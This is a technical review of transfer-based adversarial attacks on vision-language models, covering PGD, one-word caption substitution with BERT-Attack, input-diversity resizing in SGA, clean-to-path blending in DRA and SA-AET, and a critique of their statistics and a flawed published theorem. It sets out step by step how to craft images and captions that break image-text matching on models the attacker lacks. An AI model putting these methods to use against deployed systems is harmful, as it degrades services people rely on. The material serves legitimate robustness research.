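# Image mixing and attack-path sampling for adversarial images that transfer between vision-language models

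## How an adversarial image made on one model is tested on another

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly, usually too little to notice, so that a machine-learning model handles it wrongly. Most research on such images concerns classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Vision-language pretraining (VLP) models are neural networks that instead learn, from very large collections of captioned images, to match a picture with the words that describe it. An attack on a VLP model tries to break that match.

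An attacker who holds a copy of a model can compute how each pixel affects its output and change the pixels accordingly. An attacker without a copy can instead build the image using the gradients of a different model, called the surrogate model, and hope that it also works on the unseen one, called the target model. Success on the target is called transfer. The attacker finishes the image before the target receives it, and so learns nothing from the target while making it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred such attacks on classifiers. In its benchmark, a basic iterated attack built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images and a Vision Transformer on 7.5%. Researchers call the first figure white-box success and the second black-box success.

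### The four models

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, measured transfer between four VLP models of two types. Later papers have largely kept the same four.

An aligned model such as CLIP has two separate encoders, one that turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding and one that does the same for the caption. It scores an image-caption pair only by how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. A fused model such as ALBEF or TCL also has separate encoders, but it feeds their outputs into a third, shared encoder that processes image and text together. To find the caption that fits an image, a fused model uses the separate embeddings to make a shortlist, then ranks the shortlist with the shared encoder.

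| Model | Type | Image encoder | Input size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | fused | Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 384 × 384 |
| TCL | fused | Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 384 × 384 |
| CLIP-ViT | aligned | Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 224 × 224 |
| CLIP-CNN | aligned | convolutional network (ResNet-101) | 224 × 224 |

ALBEF and TCL share an architecture and differ only in their training objectives, so transfer between them is easier. Transfer between ALBEF and either version of CLIP crosses from one type of model to the other and also requires resizing the image. Lu and colleagues shrink a finished image made on ALBEF to 224 × 224 before giving it to CLIP, and enlarge an image made on CLIP before giving it to ALBEF. This resizing interpolates the pixel changes before the image reaches the target model.

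### Changing the image

The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 2/255 lets each value move by at most two steps up or down. Lu and colleagues used 2/255 and had to magnify the changes fifty times to make them visible in print. Other papers use 8/255 or 16/255, and success rates at different bounds are not comparable. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, ran the same attack from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT at all three bounds, and its success rate rose from 32.39% at 2/255 to 42.94% at 8/255 and 46.99% at 16/255.

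Within the bound, the usual procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a quantity to push up, the loss, and for VLP models the common choice is the negative of the cosine similarity between the two embeddings:

J(x, t) = − f_I(x) · f_T(t) / ( ‖f_I(x)‖ ‖f_T(t)‖ )

Here x is the image, t the caption, and f_I and f_T are the surrogate's image and text encoders. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so raising J drives the picture away from its caption. (The name says descent, though the attack climbs.) Each step then applies one formula:

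xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇ₓ J(xᵢ, t) ) )

The attacker puts the current image xᵢ through the surrogate model and computes the gradient ∇ₓJ, which gives the direction and rate at which J would change with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus. The direction is enough because, when the limit applies to each pixel separately and the loss is close to linear over a small step, the best move is to shift every pixel by the full amount in its favourable direction. The attacker adds the step size α to each pixel with that sign. Finally, the projection Π moves any pixel more than ε from its clean value back to the limit.

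*Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses a perturbation limit ε of 8/255 and ten steps of size α = 2/255. A pixel that starts at its clean value and moves in the same direction at each step reaches the limit after four steps. After that, the attack can only hold the pixel in place or move it back, so much of the later work is revising the signs of the perturbation. Lu and colleagues kept the same ratio with a smaller limit of 2/255, taking ten steps of 0.5/255.

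When the surrogate is a fused model, the attacker can target either the separate image and text embeddings or the output of the shared encoder. Lu and colleagues tried both with a simple attack on ALBEF that altered image and caption independently. Targeting the separate embeddings broke 65.69% of ALBEF's own matches, compared with 42.13% for the shared output, and also worked slightly better on TCL. Their own attack uses the separate embeddings, even for models that later fuse them.

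PGD on its own transfers badly. Lu and colleagues used it to make adversarial images on ALBEF, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, and left the captions unchanged. The images broke 52.45% of ALBEF's matches, but only 3.06% of TCL's and 8.96% of CLIP-ViT's.

### Changing the caption

Most attacks on VLP models alter the caption as well as the image. They nearly always use a method called BERT-Attack, and nearly always change only one word. To find the word that matters most, the attacker replaces each word in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and measures how far the caption's embedding shifts, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The attacker then uses BERT, a language model, to generate substitutes for that word (Lu and colleagues allow ten) and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

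In the caption "a man rides a horse", the method might replace "horse" with another noun, which doesn't have to preserve the meaning. Ren and colleagues point out that earlier work limited how many words could change but did not restrict their meaning. Changing one word can therefore make a true caption false, whereas changing the image within a bound of 2/255 leaves it looking the same to a human viewer.

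The two attacks usually run in a fixed order of text, image, text:

1. The attacker changes each clean caption so that its embedding moves away from the clean image.
2. PGD changes the image so that its embedding moves away from all of the altered captions at once, typically five.
3. The attacker goes back to the clean captions and changes them afresh, this time to move away from the altered image.

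The order became standard with the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA), which Lu and colleagues proposed and later papers used as their baseline. The order does not seem critical, since the results barely changed when Lu and colleagues reversed it. Adding another image-and-text round improved the results slightly but doubled the computation. Ren and colleagues argue that the third stage does harm.

The target model receives both the altered image and the altered captions. Unless a paper tests them separately, its success rate measures their combined effect and does not show how much each contributed.

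### Scoring the result

The main test is retrieval. In image-to-text retrieval, or text retrieval, the model ranks every caption in a collection by how well it fits a given image. In text-to-image retrieval, or image retrieval, it ranks the images by how well they fit a given caption. Nearly all published comparisons use two collections of photographs with human-written captions, Flickr30K and MSCOCO. The Flickr30K test set has 1,000 images with five captions each. The MSCOCO test set has 5,000 images, and *LiT* (2021), a paper on training image-text models, reports 25,010 captions for it.

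Recall at 1, or R@1, is the share of queries for which the model ranks a correct answer first. Each image has five correct captions, and Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, count a hit if any of the five ranks first. The attack success rate at R@1 is the share of previously correct queries that the model gets wrong after the attack. Queries the model already got wrong are excluded, so those errors don't raise the rate.

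Gao and colleagues report an attack success rate of 36.69% for SGA images built on ALBEF and tested on CLIP-ViT, in text retrieval on Flickr30K at a bound of 8/255. CLIP-ViT originally ranked a correct caption first for 815 images, and it no longer did so for 299 of them (299 / 815 = 0.3669).

The base of 815 images is inferred, because the tables print only percentages. Four of the rates that Gao and colleagues list for ALBEF to CLIP-ViT are 10.67%, 29.33%, 36.69% and 46.26%, which match 87, 239, 299 and 377 out of 815 to the last printed digit. With a wrong base, a rate printed to two decimals would match a whole number of images only about one time in twelve, so four matches are strong evidence for 815. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists a clean accuracy of 82.60% for CLIP with the same image encoder on Flickr30K,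 which would be 826 images, eleven more than 815. Differences in caption wording could account for the gap. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that putting "a photo of" in front of each caption raised R@1 by one to two points.

R@1 counts a retrieval as correct only if a right caption ranks first, so an attack can succeed with a small change in the ranking. In the same run, the success rate at R@10, which requires every right caption to fall out of the top ten, was 14.13%, or about 140 images. So at least half of the 299 images that no longer had a right caption in first place still had one in the top ten.

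A test on 815 images also carries sampling error. The standard error of a rate p on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for a rate of 36.69% is √(0.3669 × 0.6331 / 815) = 0.0169, or about 1.7 percentage points. Another 815 images of the same kind could easily have given anything from 33% to 40%. If the scores of two attacks were independent, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 2.4 points. In practice both attacks run on the same images, which normally reduces this error, but calculating the reduction requires a count of the images on which the two disagree, and the usual tables give only totals. A one-point lead is about eight images, which is weak evidence in a single column. It is somewhat better evidence if it recurs across many surrogates and targets, but those columns reuse the same 1,000 photographs, so they share some of the same sampling error.

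Lu and colleagues report a margin with their rates, for example 33.38 ± 0.35 for transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT. The margin looks like the variation between repeated runs on one test set, because it is far too small to be the sampling error for 815 images.

The other tests have more data. CLIP-ViT gets about 53% of the 5,000 MSCOCO images right, which leaves about 2,660 images to test the attack on and a standard error of roughly 0.9 points. In image retrieval on Flickr30K, CLIP-ViT answers 62.12% of the 5,000 captions correctly, or about 3,100, according to Zheng and colleagues' table. These captions aren't independent trials, because five captions share each photograph and one adversarial image can make the model fail on all five. The standard error is therefore between 0.9 and about 1.6 points.

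Results for the same attack can also differ between papers for reasons other than sampling. Ren and colleagues report a 42.94% success rate for SGA when images made on ALBEF are tested on CLIP-ViT, while Gao and colleagues report 36.69%, a gap of about 51 images. Both used the same dataset, the same number of test images and a perturbation bound of 8/255, so something in the code or the settings must differ. This is a good reason to compare attacks only within one paper's table, where a single team ran all of them.

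Researchers use two further measures when they test the images on other tasks. CIDEr scores a model's caption by how closely its phrases match those in several human captions of the same picture, with more weight on distinctive phrases. Grounding accuracy is the share of descriptions, such as "the man on the left", for which the model picks out the right region of the image. For both, a lower score after the attack means a stronger attack.

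PGD computes its gradient at the current adversarial image, but an attacker can compute it at other images instead. Input diversity, the approach SGA takes, uses resized copies of the current image. Image mixing blends the current image with another picture or with a rearranged copy of itself. Path sampling uses points between the clean image and the adversarial images of recent steps. Resizing takes the least computation of the three and was used first for VLP models, so the question for the other two is whether they improve transfer beyond what resizing achieves, and for which target models.

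## The case for plain input diversity

Resizing came first because it borrows a standard remedy from neural network training. A network trained on only one form of each picture tends to memorise that form, so engineers also train it on resized, cropped and rotated copies. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied this remedy to attacks on image classifiers. Its premise is that an iterated attack overfits its surrogate, meaning that after many steps that increase one model's loss, the pixel changes suit that model's particular weights and little else. The paper's baseline figures fit this premise. Images made with one large step on the classifier Inception-v3 fooled that model 64.6% of the time and a different classifier, ResNet-152, 21.7% of the time. Many small steps raised the first rate to 99.9% but cut the second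 to 8.9%.

On this view the gradient at any one image has a part that other models would share, because it reflects the objects in the picture, and a part peculiar to the surrogate, which depends on exactly how the pixels line up with its filters or patches. Making the picture slightly larger changes the peculiar part a great deal and the shared part very little. An attacker who averages gradients over n harmless variants T₁(x), …, Tₙ(x) therefore keeps the shared part, while the peculiar parts partly cancel:

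g(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇ₓ J(Tₖ(x))

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, call the same average "model augmentation". If a transformation barely changes the loss, the surrogate with that transformation applied to its input behaves like another model of similar accuracy. Averaging over several transformations then resembles attacking several models at once, a well-known way to improve transfer, without needing the extra models.

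### Random resizing and padding

At each step, Xie and colleagues transform the current image with probability p and otherwise leave it alone. The transformation enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size below 330 × 330, then places it at a random position on a black 330 × 330 background. The picture grows by at most a tenth and shifts by at most 31 pixels. Both operations are differentiable, so the gradient passes back through them to the original pixels, and the update differs from the basic attack only in where the attacker computes the gradient:

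xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇ₓ J(T(xᵢ; p), y) ) )

Here y is the correct label, J is the classifier's loss and T(xᵢ; p) is the image after the random choice. Each step uses a single copy, so averaging happens only across steps, as updates computed on different copies add up in the same perturbation.

With p = 0.5, the transfer rate from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 rose from 8.9% to 21.4%, while the success rate on Inception-v3 itself stayed at 99.9%. The transfer rate from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 rose from 20.8% to 53.8%. Raising p further improved transfer but somewhat lowered white-box success. Xie and colleagues also tried rotation and flipping, but random resizing with padding transferred best. They suggested that networks trained on the same data have decision boundaries of similar shape, but did not test this.

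Many later classifier attacks use more elaborate transformations, but their inventors often compared them with random resizing, the 2018 method, on unequal terms. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a method that averages over copies with random noise. With 20 copies per step, its success rate from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 was 68.62%, against 65.38% for random resizing with one copy. With 20 copies, random resizing reached 76.46%. Among the five augmentation methods the paper compared at equal numbers of copies, random resizing and a related method based on small shifts did best, and Admix, which blends in other pictures, did badly. From ResNet-50 to a Vision Transformer, the success rate was 21.2% for basic PGD, 26.5% for Admix and 36.9% for random resizing.

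*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that combining augmentations generally strengthened attacks on classifiers. But once the attack also dropped random patches of the perturbation, scaling the pixel values or mixing in other images no longer helped, possibly because the inputs no longer resembled the surrogate's training images.

The benefit also depends on the surrogate having a noisy gradient. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) measured transfer from two kinds of ImageNet classifier to four others. Random resizing raised the average success rate of a normally trained surrogate from 44.0% to 58.6%, but lowered that of a surrogate hardened by adversarial training, meaning training on attacked images, from 76.0% to 65.7%. Based on their measurements, Jiang and Chen offer a candidate explanation, which they do not claim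 to have established. Resizing distorts the gradient by about the same amount on both kinds of model, but only the normally trained one has a noisy gradient, so averaging removes enough noise to outweigh the distortion only on that model. The result is still the most direct support for the averaging account. It doesn't count against resizing in the usual VLP comparisons, because ALBEF, TCL and both versions of CLIP are normally trained.

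### A first attempt on image-text models

Before proposing their own attack, Lu and colleagues added three techniques developed for attacking classifiers to two existing attacks on VLP models, Sep-Attack and Co-Attack. Sep-Attack changes the image and the caption independently, while Co-Attack changes them together, using one caption at a time. The table gives success rates at R@1 for text retrieval on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate and a bound of 2/255. The rows marked "resizing" use the random resizing of Xie and colleagues.

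| Attack | ALBEF (white-box) | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep-Attack | 65.69 | 17.60 | 31.17 | 32.82 |
| Sep-Attack + resizing | 56.41 | 16.75 | 24.17 | 25.54 |
| Co-Attack | 77.16 | 15.21 | 23.60 | 25.12 |
| Co-Attack + resizing | 47.03 | 22.23 | 25.64 | 26.95 |
| SGA | 97.24 | 45.42 | 33.38 | 34.93 |

Random resizing helped Co-Attack a little and made Sep-Attack worse. Momentum, which smooths the update direction across steps, similarly raised Co-Attack's rate on TCL to 25.40% and lowered Sep-Attack's rate on every target. A technique designed for Vision Transformers, tested only with Sep-Attack, raised that attack's rate on TCL by less than a percentage point and lowered it on both versions of CLIP.

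Sep-Attack's fall to 24.17% is odd, because altered captions alone break 29.33% of CLIP-ViT's text retrievals, and even a useless image perturbation should leave the combined rate near that figure. The paper's supplement lists a version of Sep-Attack that targets a different set of embeddings and scores 25.40% on CLIP-ViT. If the techniques were added to that version, the choice of embeddings would explain most of the drop and resizing very little.

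Lu and colleagues conclude that classifier techniques fail on VLP models because these techniques ignore that many captions can match one image. They examined Co-Attack images that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF. On TCL, 50.50% of those images matched a caption that the attack had not used, so pushing them away from one caption had left them close to others.

### The Set-level Guidance Attack

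SGA therefore replaces the single image-caption pair with a set of images and a set of about five captions. To build the image set, the attacker makes five copies of the current adversarial image at 0.50, 0.75, 1.00, 1.25 and 1.50 times its size, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. These changes are meant to be "alignment-preserving". For example, a photograph of a man on a horse still shows a man on a horse at half the size, and a second person's caption describes the same scene. The match between image and text has the same role here as the correct label does for a classifier.

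The noise is large compared with the perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such code, a standard deviation of 0.05 is about 13 steps out of 255, while the attack may be allowed to change each pixel by only two steps. The noise only varies the gradient and is not in the finished image.

At each step the attacker adds up the losses for every pairing of a copy with an altered caption and follows the sign of the gradient of the total:

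xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇ₓ Σₛ Σₘ J( g(xᵢ, s), t′ₘ ) ) )

Here g(xᵢ, s) is the copy at scale s, and t′ₘ is the m-th altered caption. Summing gives the same update as averaging because dividing by the number of terms does not change the sign.

The double sum is simpler than it looks. J is the negative cosine similarity, so if every embedding is first scaled to length 1, the total over all pairings equals

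− ( Σₘ caption embeddingₘ ) · ( Σₛ image embeddingₛ )

The five captions thus act as one combined direction, and the attack pushes all the copies away from it. The caption embeddings stay fixed while the image changes, so extra captions add almost no computation at this stage. Each extra scale needs its own forward and backward pass through the image encoder, so the attack makes fifty such passes over ten steps, compared with ten for plain PGD.

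Lu and colleagues justify the scales by the "scale-invariant property" of deep models, citing Lin and colleagues. But Lin and colleagues divided pixel values by powers of two, which darkens the picture without resizing it. The random resizing of Xie and colleagues is a closer precedent.

SGA's clearest success was on TCL, where it reached 45.42%, about three times Co-Attack's 15.21%. On CLIP-ViT it only narrowly beat Sep-Attack, 33.38% to 31.17%, and in image retrieval it was slightly behind, 44.16% to 45.23%. The narrow lead on Flickr30K probably understates the method, because on the larger MSCOCO test set SGA reached 57.06% on CLIP-ViT while both older attacks stayed below 45%. In the opposite direction, from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, SGA reached only 13.40% on Flickr30K.

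### How much the resized copies add

The supplement by Lu and colleagues varies the two sets separately, with ALBEF as the surrogate and TCL as the target:

| Scales | Success rate (%) | Captions | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.04 | 1 | 40.04 |
| 3 | 44.57 | 2 | 45.52 |
| 5 | 45.94 | 5 | 45.94 |
| 7 | 44.15 | | |

Going from one scale to five added about twelve points, and from one caption to five about six. These figures weaken Lu and colleagues' explanation of why the classifier techniques failed. With a single caption, SGA still reached 40.04% on TCL, compared with 22.23% for Co-Attack with random resizing. The two attacks differ in other ways, including the embeddings they target on ALBEF, but missing captions can't account for most of that gap. SGA averages five copies in every step, where random resizing uses one. This probably contributes to the gap, especially since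 a bound of 2/255 leaves few useful steps over which errors could cancel.

Three scales did nearly as well as five. The printed rates are consistent with a base of 949 images for TCL, which gives 423, 436 and 419 images for three, five and seven scales. These differences are well within sampling error. The main paper gives the target as CLIP-ViT, but the supplement gives it as TCL, and the numbers match the TCL results elsewhere. So the published evidence for the choice of scales comes from the target most like the surrogate.

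Gao and colleagues tested targets of both types. They ran SGA from ALBEF with and without its image augmentation, at the larger bound of 8/255, and kept everything else the same. For text retrieval on Flickr30K:

| Target | Without (%) | With (%) | Gain (points) | Extra images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL | 70.07 | 87.88 | 17.81 | 169 of 949 |
| CLIP-ViT | 30.55 | 36.69 | 6.14 | 50 of 815 |
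| CLIP-CNN | 32.31 | 39.59 | 7.28 | 57 of 783 |

The image counts are again inferred from the percentages. The white-box success rate on ALBEF was 99.9% with or without the augmentation. In image retrieval, the gain was again larger on TCL (about 16 points) than on each version of CLIP (about 7 points).

The gain is large for TCL, ALBEF's sister model, and modest for CLIP. Without augmentation, the attack failed on 284 images against TCL and 566 against CLIP-ViT. Augmentation reduced these failures by 59% and 9%, respectively. The CLIP-ViT gain is six percentage points on 815 images, which chance would not readily produce, so resizing does help across architectures, though most of the CLIP-ViT failures remain. If averaging keeps whatever models share, these numbers may mean that ALBEF shares a lot with TCL and little with CLIP, at least in the part of the gradient that persists when the image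 is resized.

Gao and colleagues object that all of SGA's copies lie near the current adversarial image, which the surrogate's own gradients produced. They argue that averaging over these copies still overfits to the surrogate, and that the clean image is the only available image the surrogate has not influenced.

The objection that SGA's copies stay near the current image works better as a claim about content than about pixel values. Every copy, at whatever size, carries the whole of the current perturbation, and the clean image carries none of it. In pixel values, the clean image is typically nearer than the copies, because a bound of 8/255 keeps it within eight steps of the current image at every pixel and SGA's noise typically moves pixels further than that. As evidence, Gao and colleagues offer the gap between 99.9% on ALBEF and much lower rates on the other models. That gap would also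 appear if ALBEF and CLIP relied on different features, in which case computing the gradient at a better place would recover little. Gao and colleagues propose path sampling as the remedy.

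## The case for sampling between the clean image and the attack path

Gao and colleagues used this objection to design an attack they later called DRA. It resizes images as SGA does, but the images are blends of the clean image and two attacked versions of it. They reason that including some of the clean image should make the gradient depend less on the surrogate. This is plausible but far from conclusive, because the gradient at the clean image also comes from the surrogate, so the claim has to be tested by measurement.

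### One step of DRA

At each step the attacker holds three images: the clean image x, the adversarial image from the previous step xᵢ₋₁, and the current adversarial image xᵢ. If each image is a point, the three form a triangle, and any point inside it is a weighted average:

e = λx + βxᵢ₋₁ + γxᵢ, with λ + β + γ = 1

The step then runs as follows:

1. The attacker draws five random sets of weights, which give five blended images.
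2. At each blend, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss J and turns it into a trial step, which is α times the sign of the gradient.
3. The attacker adds each trial step separately to the current image and selects the blend whose trial step raises J most. This is the trial step that moves the image furthest from its caption.
4. The attacker makes five copies of the selected blend at SGA's five scales, with SGA's noise.
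5. The attacker sums the loss over the copies, takes the sign of the gradient, adds a step of size α to the current image and projects the result back within the bound.

The attack uses the trial steps only to help choose a blend and does not apply them to the image. The triangle needs a previous image, so the first of the ten steps is an ordinary SGA step that starts from a slightly noisy image.

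If a pixel has a clean value of 100, a previous value of 104 and a current value of 106, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give it a blended value of 60 + 31.2 + 10.6 = 101.8. The surrogate receives the blended image, but the update starts from the pixel's current value of 106, so a step size of 2 moves it to 108 or back to 104.

The blend can also be written in terms of the perturbation so far, δᵢ = xᵢ − x, and the last step, sᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁:

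e = x + (β + γ)δᵢ − βsᵢ

For the pixel above, this again gives 100 + 0.4 × 6 − 0.3 × 2 = 101.8. A blend is the clean image plus a scaled-down copy of the perturbation, minus part of the last step. At a bound of 8/255, the perturbation can reach 8 at each pixel while the last step is at most 2, so the triangle soon becomes long and thin. The weight on the clean image then matters much more than how the rest is split between the previous and current images.

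After the last step, T, the attacker changes one word in each caption. SGA chooses the word by the finished adversarial image alone, whereas DRA uses all three corners of the last triangle:

0.6 · J(x, t′) + 0.2 · J(x_T, t′) + 0.2 · J(x_{T−1}, t′)

The attacker chooses the altered caption t′ that maximizes this sum. Most of the weight is on the clean photograph, so the substitute word mainly has to break the match between the caption and that photograph.

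Gao and colleagues tried fourteen sets of weights for this sum. Raising the clean image's weight from 0.2 to 0.6 increased the success rate from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT from about 42% to 46%, and a weight of 0.8 gave no further improvement. The images are finished by this stage, so the gain comes from the text alone. The main results include the same row for the chosen weights, so Gao and colleagues tuned the attack on the images they then used to report it, which slightly inflates the headline figures.

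### What DRA gained

In text retrieval on Flickr30K at 8/255, DRA's attacks from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT succeeded 46.26% of the time, compared with 36.69% for SGA, a difference of 78 images out of 815. From ALBEF to TCL, the rate rose from 87.88% to 91.57%, or 35 more images out of 949. DRA beat SGA on all twelve pairs of surrogate and target, in both directions of retrieval. The smallest gains in text retrieval were about 2.7 points each, from 92.49% to 95.20% for TCL to ALBEF and from 25.08% to 27.82% for CLIP-ViT to TCL. Each amounts to about 26 images, which is close to sampling error, but twelve wins out of twelve are unlikely to be due to chance.

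DRA's lead over SGA in attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT shrinks from almost ten points at R@1 to three under the stricter R@10 test, where Gao and colleagues report success rates of 17.17% for DRA and 14.13% for SGA. Much of DRA's extra success at R@1 thus comes from correct captions that drop out of first place but stay in the top ten.

The number of blends per step hardly matters. With three to seven blends, the success rate on CLIP-ViT stayed between 45.4% and 46.3%, a difference of about seven images. A few random points are enough to get whatever benefit the triangle provides.

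Gao and colleagues also tried to measure overfitting directly, with an estimate of how much information a network's weights store, which is usually used to predict how well a trained network will generalise. They computed it for 1,000 adversarial images on all four models. During the attack, it fell and then rose sharply for SGA but stayed low for DRA. I would not rely on this result, because the weights of all four models stay fixed throughout an attack, and it is unclear what a measure of information stored in weights can tell us about an image.

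### The selection rule favours the current image

Gao and colleagues averaged the positions of the selected blends in the triangle over all the images, using each of the four models as the surrogate. The current adversarial image typically made up more than 60% of the selected blend and never more than 85%. The clean image made up 5–15% and the previous adversarial image 5–25%. They consider this a healthy mixture, since the current image's share in SGA is always 100%.

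The selection rule accounts for much of this pattern. It scores each trial step by how much it raises J at the current image. For a small step, that increase is greatest when the signs of the step match the signs of the gradient at the current image. The rule therefore tends to pick the blend whose gradient is most like the current image's own, usually the blend with the most of the current image in it, which partly undoes the sampling. If the current image itself were among the candidates, it would nearly always win, and the attack would be SGA again.

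The random draws probably also favored the current image. If the weights were spread evenly over the triangle, the current image's share would average one third. Always choosing the largest share out of five such draws would raise that average only to 63%, so no selection rule could reach averages near 85%. The published algorithm requires only that the weights sum to 1, which allows draws that favor one image.

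The rule maximises the surrogate's loss, but the attack is meant to raise the loss of a model the attacker doesn't have. The follow-up paper tested whether the same blends achieve both goals.

### Six parts of the triangle

Jia, Gao and colleagues extended DRA into an attack called SA-AET in *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (2024). They split the triangle into six smaller ones according to the order of the three weights. The last column below gives the average weights in each smaller triangle, assuming points are spread evenly within it.

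| Part | Nearest image | Second nearest | Average weights (clean, previous, current) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clean | previous | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 |
| B | previous | clean | 0.28, 0.61, 0.11 |
| C | previous | current | 0.11, 0.61, 0.28 |
| D | current | previous | 0.11, 0.28, 0.61 |
| E | current | clean | 0.28, 0.11, 0.61 |
| F | clean | current | 0.61, 0.11, 0.28 |

They made adversarial images on ALBEF using blends from one part of the triangle at a time and tested them on the other three models. Images made with blends from part A transferred best, better than those from the whole triangle, and images from part C transferred worst. The weights in the worked example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, are close to the average for part A.

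The blends DRA selected contain more than 60% of the current image and lie in parts D and E. In part A, the current image's share is always below one third. By following the surrogate's loss, DRA therefore chose blends on the opposite side of the triangle from those that transferred best.

SA-AET keeps the selection rule but applies it only to five blends from part A. This limits how much harm the rule can do, but doesn't show whether the rule helps. The ablations in both papers remove the whole triangle, and neither paper compares the rule with a random choice among the five blends. That comparison would be worth making because the trial steps cause most of DRA's extra running time.

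### A theorem about pixel interactions

Jia and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why blends should transfer better, based on the interaction between pixels. Two pixels interact to the extent that changing both raises the loss more than one would expect from changing each alone. Earlier work on classifiers found that perturbations with smaller interactions transfer better. This may be because a perturbation that relies on many pixels working together is finely tuned to one model.

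To make the calculation tractable, the theorem covers a simplified attack that adds raw gradients, without the sign function or the projection. From here on, t is the number of steps taken, as in the paper, and no longer the caption. At step t, the simplified attack adds the gradient at x + βδₜ₋₂ + γδₜ₋₁, where δ is the accumulated perturbation.

Let g be the gradient at the clean image and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the picture changes. For a small change u, the gradient at x + u is approximately g + Hu. Applying this at every step and dropping terms with more than one factor of H gives

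δₜ ≈ t·g + dₜ·Hg, where dₜ = β(t−1)(t−2)/2 + γt(t−1)/2

The first term is the clean gradient, added t times. The second is the accumulated effect of changes in the gradient along the way, which is larger when the attacker computes gradients further from the clean image.

The interaction between pixels i and j is approximately δₜ(i)·Hᵢⱼ·δₜ(j). Averaging over all pairs, and dropping terms with more than two factors of H, gives

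Iₜ = A·t² + B·[(β+γ)t³ − (3β+γ)t² + 2βt]

Here A is the average of g(i)·g(j)·Hᵢⱼ, and B is the average of g(i)·Hᵢⱼ·(Hg)(j). When β = 0 and γ = 1, the attacker always uses the current image, and the result is B·t³ + (A−B)·t², which Jia and colleagues derive separately for SGA.

This is the formula in the appendix of the 2024 preprint. The main text prints a different one, equation 11:

(β+γ)B·t³ + (A−2βB)·t² + (2A−(β+γ)B)·t + A + 2βB

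Equation 11 in Jia and colleagues' 2025 paper (*IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*) can't be right. It does not reduce to the SGA formula when β = 0 and γ = 1. It also gives 4A at t = 1, but it should give A because all versions of the attack take the same first step from the clean image. The appendix formula meets both conditions, so anyone citing the theorem should use that formula or derive it again.

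The conclusion survives the error. Subtracting the corrected formula from the SGA formula leaves

B · t(t−1) · (λt + 2β)

Averaged over all pairs of pixels, B is proportional to the squared length of Hg, so it can't be negative. Any weight on the clean image or the previous one therefore lowers the interaction from the second step onwards, unless Hg is zero.

Though a crude approximation, the formula also agrees fairly well with the six-part experiment, a comparison Jia and colleagues do not make. After ten steps, the number multiplying B is 900 for SGA. With the average weights in the table above, it is 300 for part A, 330 for F, 540 for B, 630 for E, 690 for C and 750 for D. For the whole triangle it is 540. The formula therefore ranks part A first, which matches the experiment. It ranks D last and C second to last, whereas C came last in the experiment.

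There are three reasons not to make too much of it. The first is that the theorem leaves out parts of the real attack. The attack moves each pixel by the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient, and it stops a pixel at the bound, which can happen after four steps when the bound is 8/255. The cubic growth in the formula can't continue past that point. The theorem also leaves out the selection rule.

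The second reason is that the "SGA" in the theorem is plain gradient ascent from the clean image, without resized copies. The theorem therefore compares path sampling with an attack that has no input diversity, so it can't show that path sampling improves on resizing.

Third, the formula has no optimum inside the triangle. The interaction keeps falling as λ rises, and at λ = 1 the term in B disappears. The attacker then computes every gradient at the clean image, which amounts to taking one big step. One-step attacks sometimes transfer better than iterated ones, as in Xie and colleagues' figures for classifiers, but they are much weaker on the surrogate. Moving closer to the clean image presumably hurts beyond some point, but a division into six parts is too coarse to locate it.

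Look-ahead momentum, a relative of path sampling, makes the difficulty worse. It computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current image, at the point where the recent steps would carry it next. Lin and colleagues introduced it for attacks on classifiers, and attackers have since adapted it to VLP models. Its simplest form corresponds to β = −μ and γ = 1 + μ for some positive μ, with no weight on the clean image. These values lie outside the range the theorem allows, but the algebra still works and gives 2μB·t(t−1) more interaction than SGA. Transfer should then get worse. Lin and colleagues reported that it got better, although their comparison was with ordinary momentum. Path sampling instead uses points behind the current image. If both methods improve transfer, low interaction is at best part of the reason.

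### The text-derived projection

SA-AET also changes the loss. Jia and colleagues argue that many dimensions of an image embedding are unrelated to any caption, and that these can dominate the similarity score and make the attack specific to the surrogate. They therefore compare image and text only within the space that captions occupy.

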